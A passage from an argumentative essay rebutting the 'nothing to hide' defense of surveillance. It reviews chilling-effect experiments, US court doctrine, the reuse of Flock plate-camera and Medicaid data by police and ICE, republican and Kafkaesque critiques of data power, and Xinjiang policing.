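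The promise of encryption had no measurable effect either. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the promise sounded too much like the standard instructions. People in Kazakhstan might also not have believed the promise.

*Mass Surveillance Has a "Chilling Effect" on Online Expression* (Fisher, 2016) reports that in an earlier experiment by Stoycheff, people who believe they have nothing to hide held back more than anyone else when they had a minority opinion. That result would be awkward for the nothing-to-hide argument, but the abstract of Stoycheff's own paper, *Under Surveillance* (2016), refers instead to people who accept surveillance as necessary, and they could still have plenty to hide.

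Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports the result in more detail. Supporters of surveillance spoke out more when they thought most people agreed with them and less when they thought most people didn't. People who merely tolerated surveillance did the same, but less strongly. Together, the two groups made up most of the participants. Penney's theory predicts this result, which suggests that surveillance affects even people who approve of it.

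But researchers cannot randomly assign people to support surveillance. Its supporters may already care more about fitting in, in which case they would follow the majority whether or not anyone was watching. Stoycheff also measured people's willingness to speak, not whether they spoke.

The table compares the main results.

| Study | Outcome | Type of outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penney | Views of terrorism articles on Wikipedia | Conduct | About −25%, against −15% for all of English Wikipedia |
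| Marthews and Tucker | Google searches that might cause trouble with the government | Conduct | About −10% |
| Karpa | Refusing to answer a sensitive question | Conduct in a survey | +3.3 points |
| Festic and colleagues | Comfort with sharing an opinion | Stated comfort | −0.17 on a five-point scale |
| Festic and colleagues | Searching for sensitive information | Partly conduct | Odds × 0.87 |
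| Festic and colleagues | Answering a personal question | Partly conduct | Odds × 0.77 |

Surveys tend to produce much larger numbers. Marthews and Tucker cite a November 2013 survey by the writers' organization PEN, in which 28% of responding members said they had censored themselves because of the NSA disclosures. Penney cites a poll of more than 2,200 American social media users, taken after the company Cambridge Analytica harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles. In it, 42% said the scandal had changed how they behaved on Facebook.

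These answers are hard to compare with the experiments. People may exaggerate to show disapproval, and someone who once deleted a post counts the same as someone who left Facebook. But respondents can describe changes over months or years, which a single reminder in an experiment can't reproduce.

### When people don't hold back

Some researchers looked for a chilling effect and didn't find one. Festic and colleagues' review includes three such studies.

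Researchers surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the national security law came into force and found no direct effect on what they expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and this fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully and become more politically active. One possible reason is that people feel safer writing a post when they can control who sees it. But people who fear the law may also be reluctant to say so in a survey, so the study may have missed an effect.

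Germany's NetzDG law required social media companies to act against hate speech. Researchers examined more than 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages run by political parties and news outlets. The share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but people didn't write fewer comments or change their tone. Because the law concerned removing posts rather than watching people, the study shows that users can ignore a new legal threat but doesn't show whether they ignore surveillance.

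In an Austrian study of 500 students, most of them women, researchers taught some about online data collection and others about ways to protect their privacy. Neither lesson significantly changed their behavior, and students who learned about data collection held back less over time. This conflicts with the Swiss results, where merely mentioning data collection made people less comfortable. The students may have found the facts less alarming than they had imagined, whereas the Swiss articles often described a specific danger.

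A few people react in the opposite direction. In the Swiss experiment, the estimated effect of a reminder on comfort with sharing opinions ranged across participants from a fall of about 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17. Festic and colleagues suggest that people who feel their freedom is threatened sometimes try to reassert it.

Most people in these studies went on reading, searching and answering, which is evidence against the idea that surveillance silences everybody. A defender of the strong form of the nothing-to-hide argument could reasonably conclude that the average person in a democracy gives up little lawful activity because of any one surveillance program.

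### Why a small average can matter

The average effect matters less if the people who fall silent are the ones others rely on for information. In Karpa's survey, the reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Followers of foreign media were about a third of the sample, so they accounted for roughly three-quarters of the extra refusals.

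Karpa thinks they reacted more because they knew better which opinions were dangerous. He acknowledges that many of the others may instead have already been keeping quiet, so the reminder had less speech to suppress. "Foreign media" is also a loose measure of political knowledge, because it includes Russian channels, and only about a third of those that participants named were openly opposed to the government. Karpa also expected university graduates to react more, but they didn't differ significantly from other people.

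Without the reminder, followers of foreign media were about 14 points less likely to refuse a question than similar people who didn't follow foreign media. The reminder, a few sentences on a screen, narrowed that gap by more than a third, but the followers were still about 9 points less likely to refuse.

When a few people stop answering a question, public opinion can also appear to change. Among respondents who got only the standard instructions, 43.3% said the war in Ukraine was not justified and 25.1% said it was. Among those who got the reminder, the figures were 39.2% and 26.0%. Counting only people who answered, opposition appeared to fall from 63% to 60%, though there's no reason to think anyone had changed their mind. The effect on this question was only marginally significant, so the exact numbers could be off. The mechanism still matters because people decide whether to protest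 partly by judging how many others agree with them.

As Solove argued, this harms even people who aren't chilled themselves. A man who never discusses politics can truthfully say that cameras and data collection haven't changed his behavior, but he may rely on someone whose behavior has changed to tell him about a polluted river or a corrupt mayor.

The evidence that politically informed people hold back most comes from one country where criticizing the government is risky, so it is uncertain how far this applies to democracies. In Switzerland, Festic and colleagues found no consistent evidence that reminders affected people differently by age, sex or education, although women, older people and less educated people were less comfortable overall. They did not compare people by political knowledge.

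### What American courts want to see

American courts have mostly refused to treat a chilling effect from surveillance as an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenged an Army program that gathered information about civilians, arguing that its very existence deterred them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case for lack of standing, the requirement that people who sue must show an injury of their own. The Court said a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm (quoted in Penney).

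The Court relied on *Laird* in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), which it decided a few months before Snowden's disclosures. It dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs' fears were too speculative, and described the steps they had taken to avoid being monitored as self-inflicted injuries.

Part of this doubt was about facts. Schauer himself had written that the assumptions behind chilling effects were "most likely unprovable," and later scholars called the evidence flimsy. Those factual doubts are much harder to defend now. A person's fear may be subjective, but whether she opens an article or answers a question is observable, and the Swiss and Kazakh experiments give good evidence that reminders of surveillance can deter people from doing such things.

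But the studies don't help an individual plaintiff much. If views of an article fall by 10%, nobody can tell which readers stayed away, so the drop doesn't show a court that the plaintiff was one of them. The studies are more useful to an organization that loses readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and eight other organizations sued the NSA in March 2015, and Penney later served as an unpaid expert witness for Wikimedia. A trial court dismissed the case in October 2015 for lack of standing.

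Courts also question whether the government is responsible. If it wouldn't have punished anyone for reading about dirty bombs, a judge may think that readers who stayed away have only themselves to blame. But judges regularly strike down vague laws because people might give up lawful speech to stay safe, without requiring proof that the government would have prosecuted them. Someone who can't find out what an agency collects or how it uses the data is at least as uncertain as someone reading a vague law.

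Courts still have a practical reason to be cautious, because if feeling chilled were enough to bring a case, almost anyone could challenge almost any surveillance program. Judges could address this by requiring evidence that plaintiffs changed their behavior and had a good reason to, which would exclude most people who merely dislike being watched. Whether such a change should count as an injury is a legal choice that experiments can't settle.

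### Does it matter whether AI is watching?

None of these studies compared people who thought an AI system was watching them with people who thought a person was, so they can't show whether AI makes the chilling effect stronger or weaker. There are plausible arguments for both.

In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Marthews and Tucker conclude from research after Snowden's disclosures that mass digital surveillance does chill people, but they also describe why the effect might be weaker than that of targeted surveillance. A driver who sees a police car by the road may panic, yet hardly care that the NSA collects everyone's data. The police car suggests that an officer is interested in her. Mass collection doesn't single anyone out, whereas even East Germany, with its huge network of informers, kept files on only a little more than a third of its people.

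AI could remove much of this difference, because it can give each person the attention that used to require an officer. In Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, Schneier and Penney imagine cameras that recognize a person who drops litter or crosses against the light, record the offense under their name and fine them at once. They also describe a man in Beijing who had failed to repay his loans. Cameras identified him at an intersection, and a billboard showed his face and name and labeled him untrustworthy.

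Individual attention of this kind can have a much larger effect than a general warning. Penney describes the case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York. In August 2020, dozens of police officers surrounded his apartment over his use of a megaphone at a protest, and the police later confirmed that they had used facial recognition in the investigation. The case against him failed, but he became more cautious in his activism and turned down a dream job. The siege probably frightened him more than the software did, but facial recognition makes it easier for the police to find other protesters.

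Schneier and Penney worry most about how AI surveillance would affect social change. They point out that same-sex relationships and marijuana were both once illegal and widely considered immoral. Opinion changed before the law did, and they think this was possible only because some people broke the rules in private and showed others that it did no harm. If AI had caught all of them, others might have had no one to learn from.

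Unlike the other evidence, this concerns people who were breaking the law. The nothing-to-hide argument doesn't protect them, because it treats whatever is illegal today as wrongdoing that people have no right to conceal. By that standard, a gay man who hid his relationship in 1955 had something to hide, but few people who use the argument now would want the police of 1955 to have had better surveillance tools.

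Schneier and Penney overstate their case when they write that social progress becomes "impossible" to the extent that surveillance chills experiments with forbidden conduct. Many gay people changed minds by living and campaigning openly, at great risk, and some would have done so under heavier surveillance. Most of the lawbreaking that cameras deter, such as theft, also does nothing for social progress. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which forbidden conduct a later generation will accept, so a system that enforces every rule perfectly would suppress that conduct along with the rest.

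## How data collected for one purpose come to serve another

The fifth assumption behind the nothing-to-hide argument is that data serve only the purpose given for collecting them. If that were true, a driver who passes a police camera meant to find stolen cars would not have to wonder what else the police might do with the picture. In practice, large collections of data are routinely used for other purposes.

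### Why reuse is normal

Collecting data is expensive, but searching existing data costs almost nothing. Flock Safety, the most prominent American maker of license-plate cameras, leases each one for around $3,000 a year, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026). No school district would pay for thousands of cameras to find out where a pupil's family sleeps. But once the police have installed them, an officer can check in seconds.

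After data are collected, new users ask for them. Flock's founder, Garrett Langley, built his first camera after a string of smash-and-grab thefts in his Atlanta neighborhood. Immigration officers, school officials and many others later found the records useful for purposes unrelated to such thefts. Officials who hold the data have little reason to refuse these requests, since they lose nothing by sharing them and the people in the records will probably never know.

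Older software made it harder to reuse data for a new purpose. A program written to find stolen cars couldn't look for anything else until a programmer changed it, and somebody often had to sort through the results by hand. With a general-purpose model, a user only has to type a new question. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) argues that existing LLMs could already combine scattered records and analyze them in real time, so only policy and budgets now limit such surveillance. Ball's opening scenario, in which the government identifies protesters before they reach the street, is hypothetical, but AI search already saves labor. On Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, a police operator says that finding one car sometimes meant looking through 6,000 camera hits, and that the AI search now brings up three.

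Many secondary uses of data are beneficial. The camera company Flock told Axios that it had aided about 1 million police investigations in the previous year and helped to find about 10,000 missing people (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). These are the company's own figures, and "aided" could mean very little in some cases. But few people would want an officer to ignore an abducted child because the city had bought its cameras to catch thieves. Critics therefore need a way to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable reuse.

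### Contextual integrity

In her theory of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people share information within settings, such as medicine, school or friendship, and that each setting has norms about where the information may go. These norms depend on whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Moving information out of its setting can violate those norms even if the information was never secret.

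Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, keeps its patients' home addresses. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, now uses those addresses to find people it may deport.

| Part of the norm | Original flow | New flow |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A patient | The same patient |
| Kind of information | Home address | Home address |
| Sender | The patient | The health program |
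| Recipient | The health program | ICE |
| Terms | To get medical care | To find people to deport |

Her neighbors and mail carrier have always known her address, so it is hard to explain what she lost if privacy means secrecy. On Nissenbaum's account, the address reached a new recipient under new terms, and she would probably never have agreed to either.

For Nissenbaum, a new flow of data that breaks an old norm can still be justified if it serves important values better than the old flow did, including the purposes of the setting itself. Doctors in most US states must report gunshot wounds to the police, for instance, and most people accept that. A defender of ICE could argue that a government should be free to use its own records to enforce its own laws. The strength of that argument depends largely on whether immigrants stop going to the doctor, because a health program that frightens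 patients away isn't serving its purpose.

The theory is harder to apply to roadside cameras, which are too new to have settled norms. The best substitute is probably what officials told the public when they installed the cameras. In Ridgeland, Mississippi, for example, the police chief said the cameras helped solve cases from "theft to crimes of violence."

### What a Flock camera records

A Flock camera photographs every passing car. Software turns the image into a text record of the license plate, make, color and details such as a roof rack, a bumper sticker or a broken window, and stores it with the time and place. The company says its more than 120,000 cameras make 20 billion plate scans a month, or roughly 70 for every registered vehicle in the country.

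Each police department decides who else may search the records from its license plate cameras. According to the UW Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a department can share them with nobody, with particular agencies, with every agency in its state or within a certain distance, or with the whole national network. Private customers can share their records too, and Home Depot and Lowe's automatically share theirs with the police. An officer doesn't need a warrant to search. She enters a plate number and a reason and sees where the cameras have recorded the car. She can also put the plate on a "hot list" to be alerted the next time the car passes a camera.

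The network logs every search, along with the officer's agency, the stated reason and the number of cameras searched. Most of what outsiders know about how police use the network comes from public records requests for these logs. The logs don't include search results, so they are good evidence of what officers searched for but much weaker evidence of what they did next.

Flock's newer tools don't need a plate number. FreeForm accepts descriptions such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and can send an alert when someone matching the description appears. It searches for people in ordinary video rather than plate-reader images, and doesn't use facial recognition. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people, some of which mentioned a person's race or signs of their politics.

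Another product, Nova, combines plate records with a police department's own files, jail records and material from the open internet. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a company webinar in which a Flock manager imagined stopping a driver and looking him up. Nova would show that police had dealt with him before at illegal street-racing events. Those records, which officers had made for other reasons, could lead the officer to tow his car and hold it for 90 days instead of writing a ticket.

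Flock is also testing a tool that searches for people and vehicles by how they move, without a plate, name or crime to start from. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reports that journalists at *WIRED* reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The journalists could see the search forms and intended workflows but not the checks that run on Flock's servers, and the files don't show that any officer has used the tool in a real investigation.

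### School districts, loud music and immigration

Some of the reuse is petty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, went through millions of logged searches and found 26 agencies that had used the network over noise complaints, including the police in Ridgeland. Other agencies searched for job applicants' cars. Buford City Schools in Georgia, which has about 6,000 students, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether families lived in the district. These made up over half of its searches, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks across the country.

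The district defended the practice, saying that its schools are highly sought after and that residency fraud is a continuing problem. The district has a legitimate interest in who attends its schools. But a search that shows where a family's car is at night can also show where it was on Sunday morning, which the district has no legitimate reason to know.

The reason logged for a search can also be misleading. When EFF asked the police in Davidson, North Carolina, about a search labeled "Employment Background," the chief replied that the investigator had worded the reason poorly and that the search concerned a possible violation of a protective order, which a background check had turned up.

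A records request to the police in Danville, Illinois, revealed immigration searches in May 2025. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Some of the federal investigations may have had nothing to do with immigration, but many officers had typed "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason for the lookup. 404 Media also reported that in Florida, even Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission police regularly ran lookups for ICE.

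Border Patrol also had its own access to police cameras in Washington, where state law bars police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. The University of Washington researchers obtained logs from across the state. At least eight agencies appeared to have chosen to share their cameras with Border Patrol at some point in 2025. Between May and August, Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly agreed to give it access.

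How Border Patrol got access to those ten departments' data is disputed. The deputy police chief of Renton, one of the ten, said in an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that nobody there had clicked a box to let federal agencies in. Critics concluded that Flock had opened a back door to the whole network. The researchers thought it was also possible that some departments had unknowingly let Border Patrol in by switching on the national search option, but they couldn't tell from the records they obtained.

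Flock conceded part of the criticism. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) wrote that the company had run limited pilot programs with Customs and Border Protection, which includes Border Patrol, and with an investigative branch of ICE. He said the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl. He also admitted that some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate and that it had not set up separate permissions for federal users. Flock paused the pilots in August 2025.

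ICE can ask a local officer to search Flock's plate-reader data on its behalf. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*, reported in November that ICE had made thousands of lookups this way. A Flock spokesperson replied that the company is the only major plate-reader provider without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. Both can be true because ICE doesn't need a contract if a police department that has one runs the search.

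### Protesters, an abortion and officers' former partners

For its study of protests, EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches that some 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of protest-related searches, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. After the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration in June 2025, police in Tempe, Arizona, appear to have searched 425 networks for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period.

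Police ran some of these searches to protect the protesters. In Wichita, Kansas, they ran 22 after a tip that someone planned to cause harm during protests. The hundreds of searches known to concern protests are also fewer than one in 12,000 of the 12 million total. The true number could be much higher, because police entered vague reasons such as "investigation" for about a fifth of all searches, and the logs don't show how many of those concerned protests. The evidence establishes that police use the network to look for people who attended demonstrations, but not that they do so often or that most of the people they looked for were suspected only of protesting.

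In the best-documented case, a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched twice for a woman's car on May 9, 2025, giving the reason as "had an abortion, search for female." The second search covered a month of records from 83,345 cameras, some in Washington and Illinois, where the law protects access to abortion. After 404 Media found the search record, the sheriff said the woman's family had feared she would bleed to death. Flock said the police had been looking for a missing person and had never suspected her of a crime.

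Documents that EFF later obtained contradict much of this. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a nonviable fetus, and both searches carried its case number. The lead detective swore that officers had asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. The prosecutors said Texas law didn't allow it. Her partner had reported her two weeks after the abortion, and he now faces charges of assaulting her. The sergeant said in a report written after the story broke that he had been worried about her safety. He may have been, but his search was part of an investigation that treated her abortion as a possible crime.

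In other cases, officers used the data for personal reasons. *The Washington Post* reviewed police and court records and found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing license plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. Marci Bakely's former boyfriend, a police chief in Georgia, looked up her car and her teenage daughter's about 600 times. She learned how often he had done it from a website that collects police search logs. State investigators arrested him, but he died before a trial.

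An investor in Flock called such cases "an infinitesimally small number." The 46 officers are about one in 3,000 of Flock's 140,000 active users. But that figure includes only officers who were caught, and people receive no notice when an officer looks up their car.

Langley told the *Post* that misuse is inevitable and that Flock's role is to help departments catch it afterward. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that the company went further in August 2026, giving police customers until January 1 to require a case code for each search and turn on a tool that flags unusual ones. Departments will be able to block outside searches for particular kinds of offense, such as immigration violations. Flock is also cutting its standard storage period from 30 days to seven.

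The code requirement might deter a jealous officer, but it wouldn't have stopped the Texas search, which already had a case number. Blocking searches by type of offense depends on officers describing them honestly. ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* points out that officers got past an earlier filter by typing "investigation" or "hehehe." The shorter storage period may matter more, since it works whatever the officer's reason. With seven days of records, the sergeant couldn't have searched a month of the woman's travels. But departments can still choose to keep records longer.

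### Health records and immigration enforcement

Drivers can at least try to avoid Flock's cameras, but immigration officers also reuse records that people had to hand over to get services they needed, such as medical care.

ICE's main tool for using data collected for other purposes is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), which Palantir built. According to 404 Media's *'ELITE'*, the tool shows officers a map of people they might deport, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, and from other sources. ICE uses the map to find places where many such people may live. Unusually strong evidence supports this account, including internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. 404 Media later published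 a version of the user guide.

Fortune (2026) reports that, besides ELITE, Palantir has a $30 million contract through 2027 to design ImmigrationOS, an AI platform that will "track immigrants' movements." Palantir's older tool for ICE, FALCON-SA, already linked government files to commercial ones. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security answered *Fortune*'s questions about how officers use ELITE.

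Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest people* questions whether officers can lawfully act on a probability. The score concerns only where a person lives, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the person who opens the door is the one in the dossier, or whether the government has the right to deport that person. There are no public figures on how often the scores are right.

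EFF had warned that the administration was putting all the government's information behind a single AI-driven search page, and it called the reporting on ELITE the first evidence that its fears had come true. The published material supports only the narrower conclusion that ICE combines several agencies' records to find people it wants to deport. That is still enough to undermine the fifth assumption, because people enroll in Medicaid for health coverage, not so that ICE can find them.

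The Medicaid case also shows how hard it is to confine records even to their new purpose. More than 20 states sued to stop the sharing. In December 2025 federal judge Vince Chhabria ruled that health officials could give ICE certain details from those states, such as home addresses and birth dates, but only for immigrants without lawful status. The next month the officials sent far more than he had allowed, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). One dataset, of refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Another covered millions of people, many of whom the ruling was meant to protect, and ICE passed it on to Palantir.

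Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, and ICE had to delete the data it should never have received. In July the government admitted that health officials had accidentally sent ICE the larger dataset again. An ICE official declared that staff had deleted the new copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day after the new copy was discovered, a broader search found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. The official then wrote that it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had found every version. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset.

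These filings prove careless handling of millions of people's records, but not that ICE arrested anybody because of the extra data. The repeated errors look more like incompetence than a plan. That may be little comfort to a citizen in the Minnesota file, because ICE received the details she had given to a health program even though a court had ruled that it couldn't have them.

### Faces, posts and people who watch ICE

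ICE has also found a new use for border photographs. In 2025, 404 Media reported that ICE officers could identify people by pointing a phone at their faces, using an app called Mobile Fortify. The app relied on a facial recognition system that the government ordinarily uses to check travelers entering or leaving the country. Tourists and returning citizens who look into an airport camera to prove their passports are theirs probably don't expect to help the government recognize people on the street.

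Social media posts are also used for purposes other than the ones they were written for. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) describes software from Palantir and Babel Street that gathers public and private information about people and looks for patterns in it. Epstein writes that the State Department uses similar technology in a program to revoke visas, and that it has extended social media checks to visa applicants. He also says, relying on a news report, that the software flags criticism of the Trump administration as "suspicious activity." This is a much stronger claim than that officials read applicants' posts.

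Epstein, who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, adds that location data make it easy for agents to track people who peacefully observe ICE at work. He cites a Minnesota Public Radio report in which advocates say ICE has used private data to intimidate observers. This may well be true, but the claim lacks the kind of documents that support the ELITE and Medicaid stories.

The evidence that Border Patrol has searched for its opponents' cars is firmer. According to EFF's protest records, it ran three Flock searches in June 2025 with the reason "Portland Riots." It ran seven more, with the reason "assault on agent," for a man who had raised his middle finger at vehicles carrying detainees and then allegedly pulled in front of one and slowed down, forcing it to brake hard. Federal prosecutors charged him. If he did what they allege, agents had a good reason to look for him, so the case doesn't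 prove that they were retaliating for the gesture.

### Who counts as innocent

When Flock's cameras were used to catch thieves, an innocent driver was one who hadn't stolen anything. Bakely was innocent by that or any other standard, but a police chief still followed her car for more than a year. The woman in Texas hadn't stolen anything either. Police considered her a suspect in something else, and prosecutors told them the state could not legally charge her.

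Other people in these records may have broken a rule. A parent in Buford may have lied about an address, and a Medicaid patient may have no right to be in the country. A defender of the nothing-to-hide argument may be right that they had something to hide all along, but officials didn't ask the public to accept searches for such violations. Someone who says she has nothing to hide from a plate camera is thinking of theft and violent crime. She can't promise that she will have nothing to hide from a school district, an immigration officer or a former boyfriend who is a police officer, because she doesn't know who will search the records or what they will look for.

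Finding a kidnapper may justify searching 80,000 cameras, but investigating a loud stereo doesn't, so anyone making the strong form of the nothing-to-hide argument has to weigh each use of the data separately. They can't weigh uses that nobody has thought of yet. The number of possible new uses depends partly on how long the data are kept. If a city deletes its license plate records after seven days, someone with a new purpose can search only the past week, whereas a health program may keep a patient's address for years.

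## Why those who hold the data gain power over the innocent

The sixth assumption behind the nothing-to-hide argument is that only wrongdoers need fear the people who hold the data. Marci Bakely had done nothing wrong, but her former boyfriend could follow her car because he was a police chief. A defender of the argument can call him a rogue and ask for better hiring. Three older arguments are harder to dismiss because they apply even when the people being watched have no guilty secrets and no official is corrupt.

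### Power that nobody uses

The first comes from republican political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates it with a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. Defining freedom as the absence of interference implies that this slave is fairly free, and that he becomes freer as he learns to stay on the master's good side, which republicans find absurd. Philip Pettit, who has done most to develop the theory, holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis." Power is arbitrary when nothing effectively controls it, and Pettit calls being subject to such power domination.

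In *Privacy in the Republic*, the legal scholar Andrew Roberts (2019) applies this to personal information. Suppose someone secretly reads a man's browsing history, learns something shameful and does nothing with it. Nobody has interfered with the man, and he behaves as before because he doesn't know. Most people still feel that he has lost something, and Roberts thinks only the republican theory explains what that is. The person who read the history can now threaten or expose him at any time, so his choices depend on that person's goodwill.

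That man did have something to hide, but other examples in Roberts's thesis involve people who may not. If employers secretly consult a database before hiring, whoever runs it can take away the job prospects of anyone they choose to list. Someone who knows that a woman is afraid of Smith can keep her away from a meeting by mentioning that Smith may be there, even though her fear is nothing to be ashamed of.

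The historian Quentin Skinner used the theory against the nothing-to-hide argument in an interview with Richard Marshall that he expanded after the Snowden disclosures. William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, had told Parliament that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. Skinner replied that an unchecked power to read someone's emails takes away her liberty even if nobody reads them. He also said that this freedom "can be guaranteed only where there is no surveillance." The theory doesn't support that stronger claim, since power under proper control isn't arbitrary, and Skinner conceded that security may require some surveillance. He wanted people to know in advance what the state watches, why, and what penalties they could face, and he wanted the watchers to answer to Parliament as well as to ministers.

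Several philosophers object that domination is just the risk of interference. They would say that a person has lost almost nothing if an official will almost certainly never misuse their file. Pettit answers that a slave is still dominated even if the master is reliably kind. His answer is convincing for slavery, where the master may do nearly anything, but less convincing for a clerk who could look up an address and would probably be fired for it.

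For surveillance, though, the two sides ask for much the same thing. A database can outlast the officials who built it, so the risk of misuse has to stay low even under people who haven't been hired or elected yet, and whose characters nobody can vouch for. The only good reason to expect a low risk is a check that would also stop a bad official, which is what the republicans want.

The philosopher David Archard objects that someone who can't act merely because others know things about her has a weak personality, and that this is her problem rather than theirs. Roberts replies with surveys in which people say they value privacy and with research on how bad moods make people more deferential. That research wasn't about surveillance, and Roberts didn't need it, because on his theory the man with the browsing history is dominated even though he isn't inhibited at all.

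### Files that people cannot see or contest

In Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, two officials tell Josef K. that he is under arrest but can't tell him why, because they don't know. A secret court has a file on him and is making decisions about his life. Solove compares databases to the novel because most of the information they hold isn't sensitive. Few people hide which hotels they stay in or what they drink, and few would behave differently if others knew. The problem arises when an institution uses such facts to make important decisions about people who can't see or contest the file. Solove calls this exclusion and likens it to a failure of due process, the fair procedure a government owes people before it acts against them.

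Indifference and error do enough damage in such a system, even if nobody in it is malicious. The officials who reviewed Dutch parents' benefit claims were in much the same position as K.'s guards, because their software gave them a score without a reason.

A defender can reply that investigations often need secrecy. A terrorist who could request his file would learn how close the police were. Better records can also protect the innocent. For example, posts tagged with her location could have kept Kimberlee Williams out of jail. On this view, innocent people should want fuller files and fairer procedures.

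The defender is right that deleting data doesn't fix a bad procedure. But investigations rarely need complete secrecy, because a judge or an inspector can read a file that its subject isn't allowed to see. And in Williams's case, records were available, but no detective looked at them.

Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control*, doubt that giving people more rights over their files would help much, though most privacy laws rely on such rights, such as the right to see, correct or delete data. Kafka's characters submit to authority even when nobody forces them and then blame themselves, and Solove and Hartzog think that people who receive control over their data will "give it right back." They want the law to restrict what organizations may do with data, whatever individuals agree to. A novel is weak evidence about human nature, and they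 admit that Kafka exaggerates. But their practical point doesn't depend on him, because people don't have time to check hundreds of files and can't correct files they have never heard of.

### Why one person's indifference affects others

The political scientist Priscilla Regan argued in *Legislating Privacy* (1995) that privacy matters to society as well as to individuals, because nearly everyone wants some of it, democracy depends on it, and technology makes it hard for one person to have any unless everyone has roughly the same minimum. The last reason, which she calls privacy's collective value, bears most directly on people with nothing to hide, who seem entitled to give up their own privacy if they don't mind being watched.

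Suppose that 100 people in a city leak documents to journalists, and all of them use an encrypted messaging app. If 200,000 other residents use it too, only one user in 2,001 is a source, so the police learn almost nothing from knowing that someone has the app. If only 400 of those other residents keep it because the rest feel they have nothing to hide, one user in five is a source, and the police can investigate every user. The residents who left stopped providing cover for the sources, even though they revealed no one's secrets. Dissidents and members of persecuted minorities lose the same protection.

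People can each make a sensible choice and still all end up worse off. Imagine that an app offers each of 1,000 neighbors $10 to upload their contacts, and that each upload takes two cents' worth of privacy from every neighbor. Whatever the others do, each neighbor gains $9.98 by accepting. But if they all accept, each receives $10 and loses $20 worth of privacy.

Fairfield and Engel, two legal scholars, note that economic theory predicts this outcome even if everyone values privacy equally. But they are more hopeful, because people in experiments cooperate far more than the theory predicts, and institutions such as communication and sanctions can help them cooperate. Communities might therefore protect privacy without heavy-handed government. That seems more plausible for a newsroom than for millions of phone customers, who can't talk to one another or see who gave in. In *Response to Privacy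 as a Public Good*, Regan (2016) considers what kind of government intervention might be necessary.

The weakness of the public-good argument is that the 200,000 users who hide a journalist's source also hide a man who trades images of child abuse, and catching him benefits the public too. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni regards privacy as a license that society grants, and thinks it must often give way to the common good. Solove agrees that society has interests on both sides. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether privacy should prevail, though it does show that a person who says "I don't mind" speaks only for herself.

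### What police in Xinjiang counted as suspicious

The three arguments offer little evidence of how often the holders of data abuse their power. The worst documented case is Xinjiang, in northwest China, where the government has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, examines a phone app that police there used to work with a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The organization obtained the app in early 2018 and had a German security firm reverse engineer it. By estimates it considered credible, up to a million people were then in "political education" camps.

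The platform collected records about everyone in the region and sent officers orders to investigate anything irregular. At gas stations, for example, drivers had to swipe their identity cards while equipment read their license plates. If the driver wasn't the car's registered owner, an officer could receive an order to find out why. The officer picked a reason from a menu and recorded whether the matter needed further investigation.

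Most of the behavior that attracted attention had no clear connection with terrorism. It included:

- using an unusual amount of electricity
- avoiding the front door or not socializing with neighbors
- staying abroad "for too long"
- having WhatsApp or any of 50 other listed internet tools
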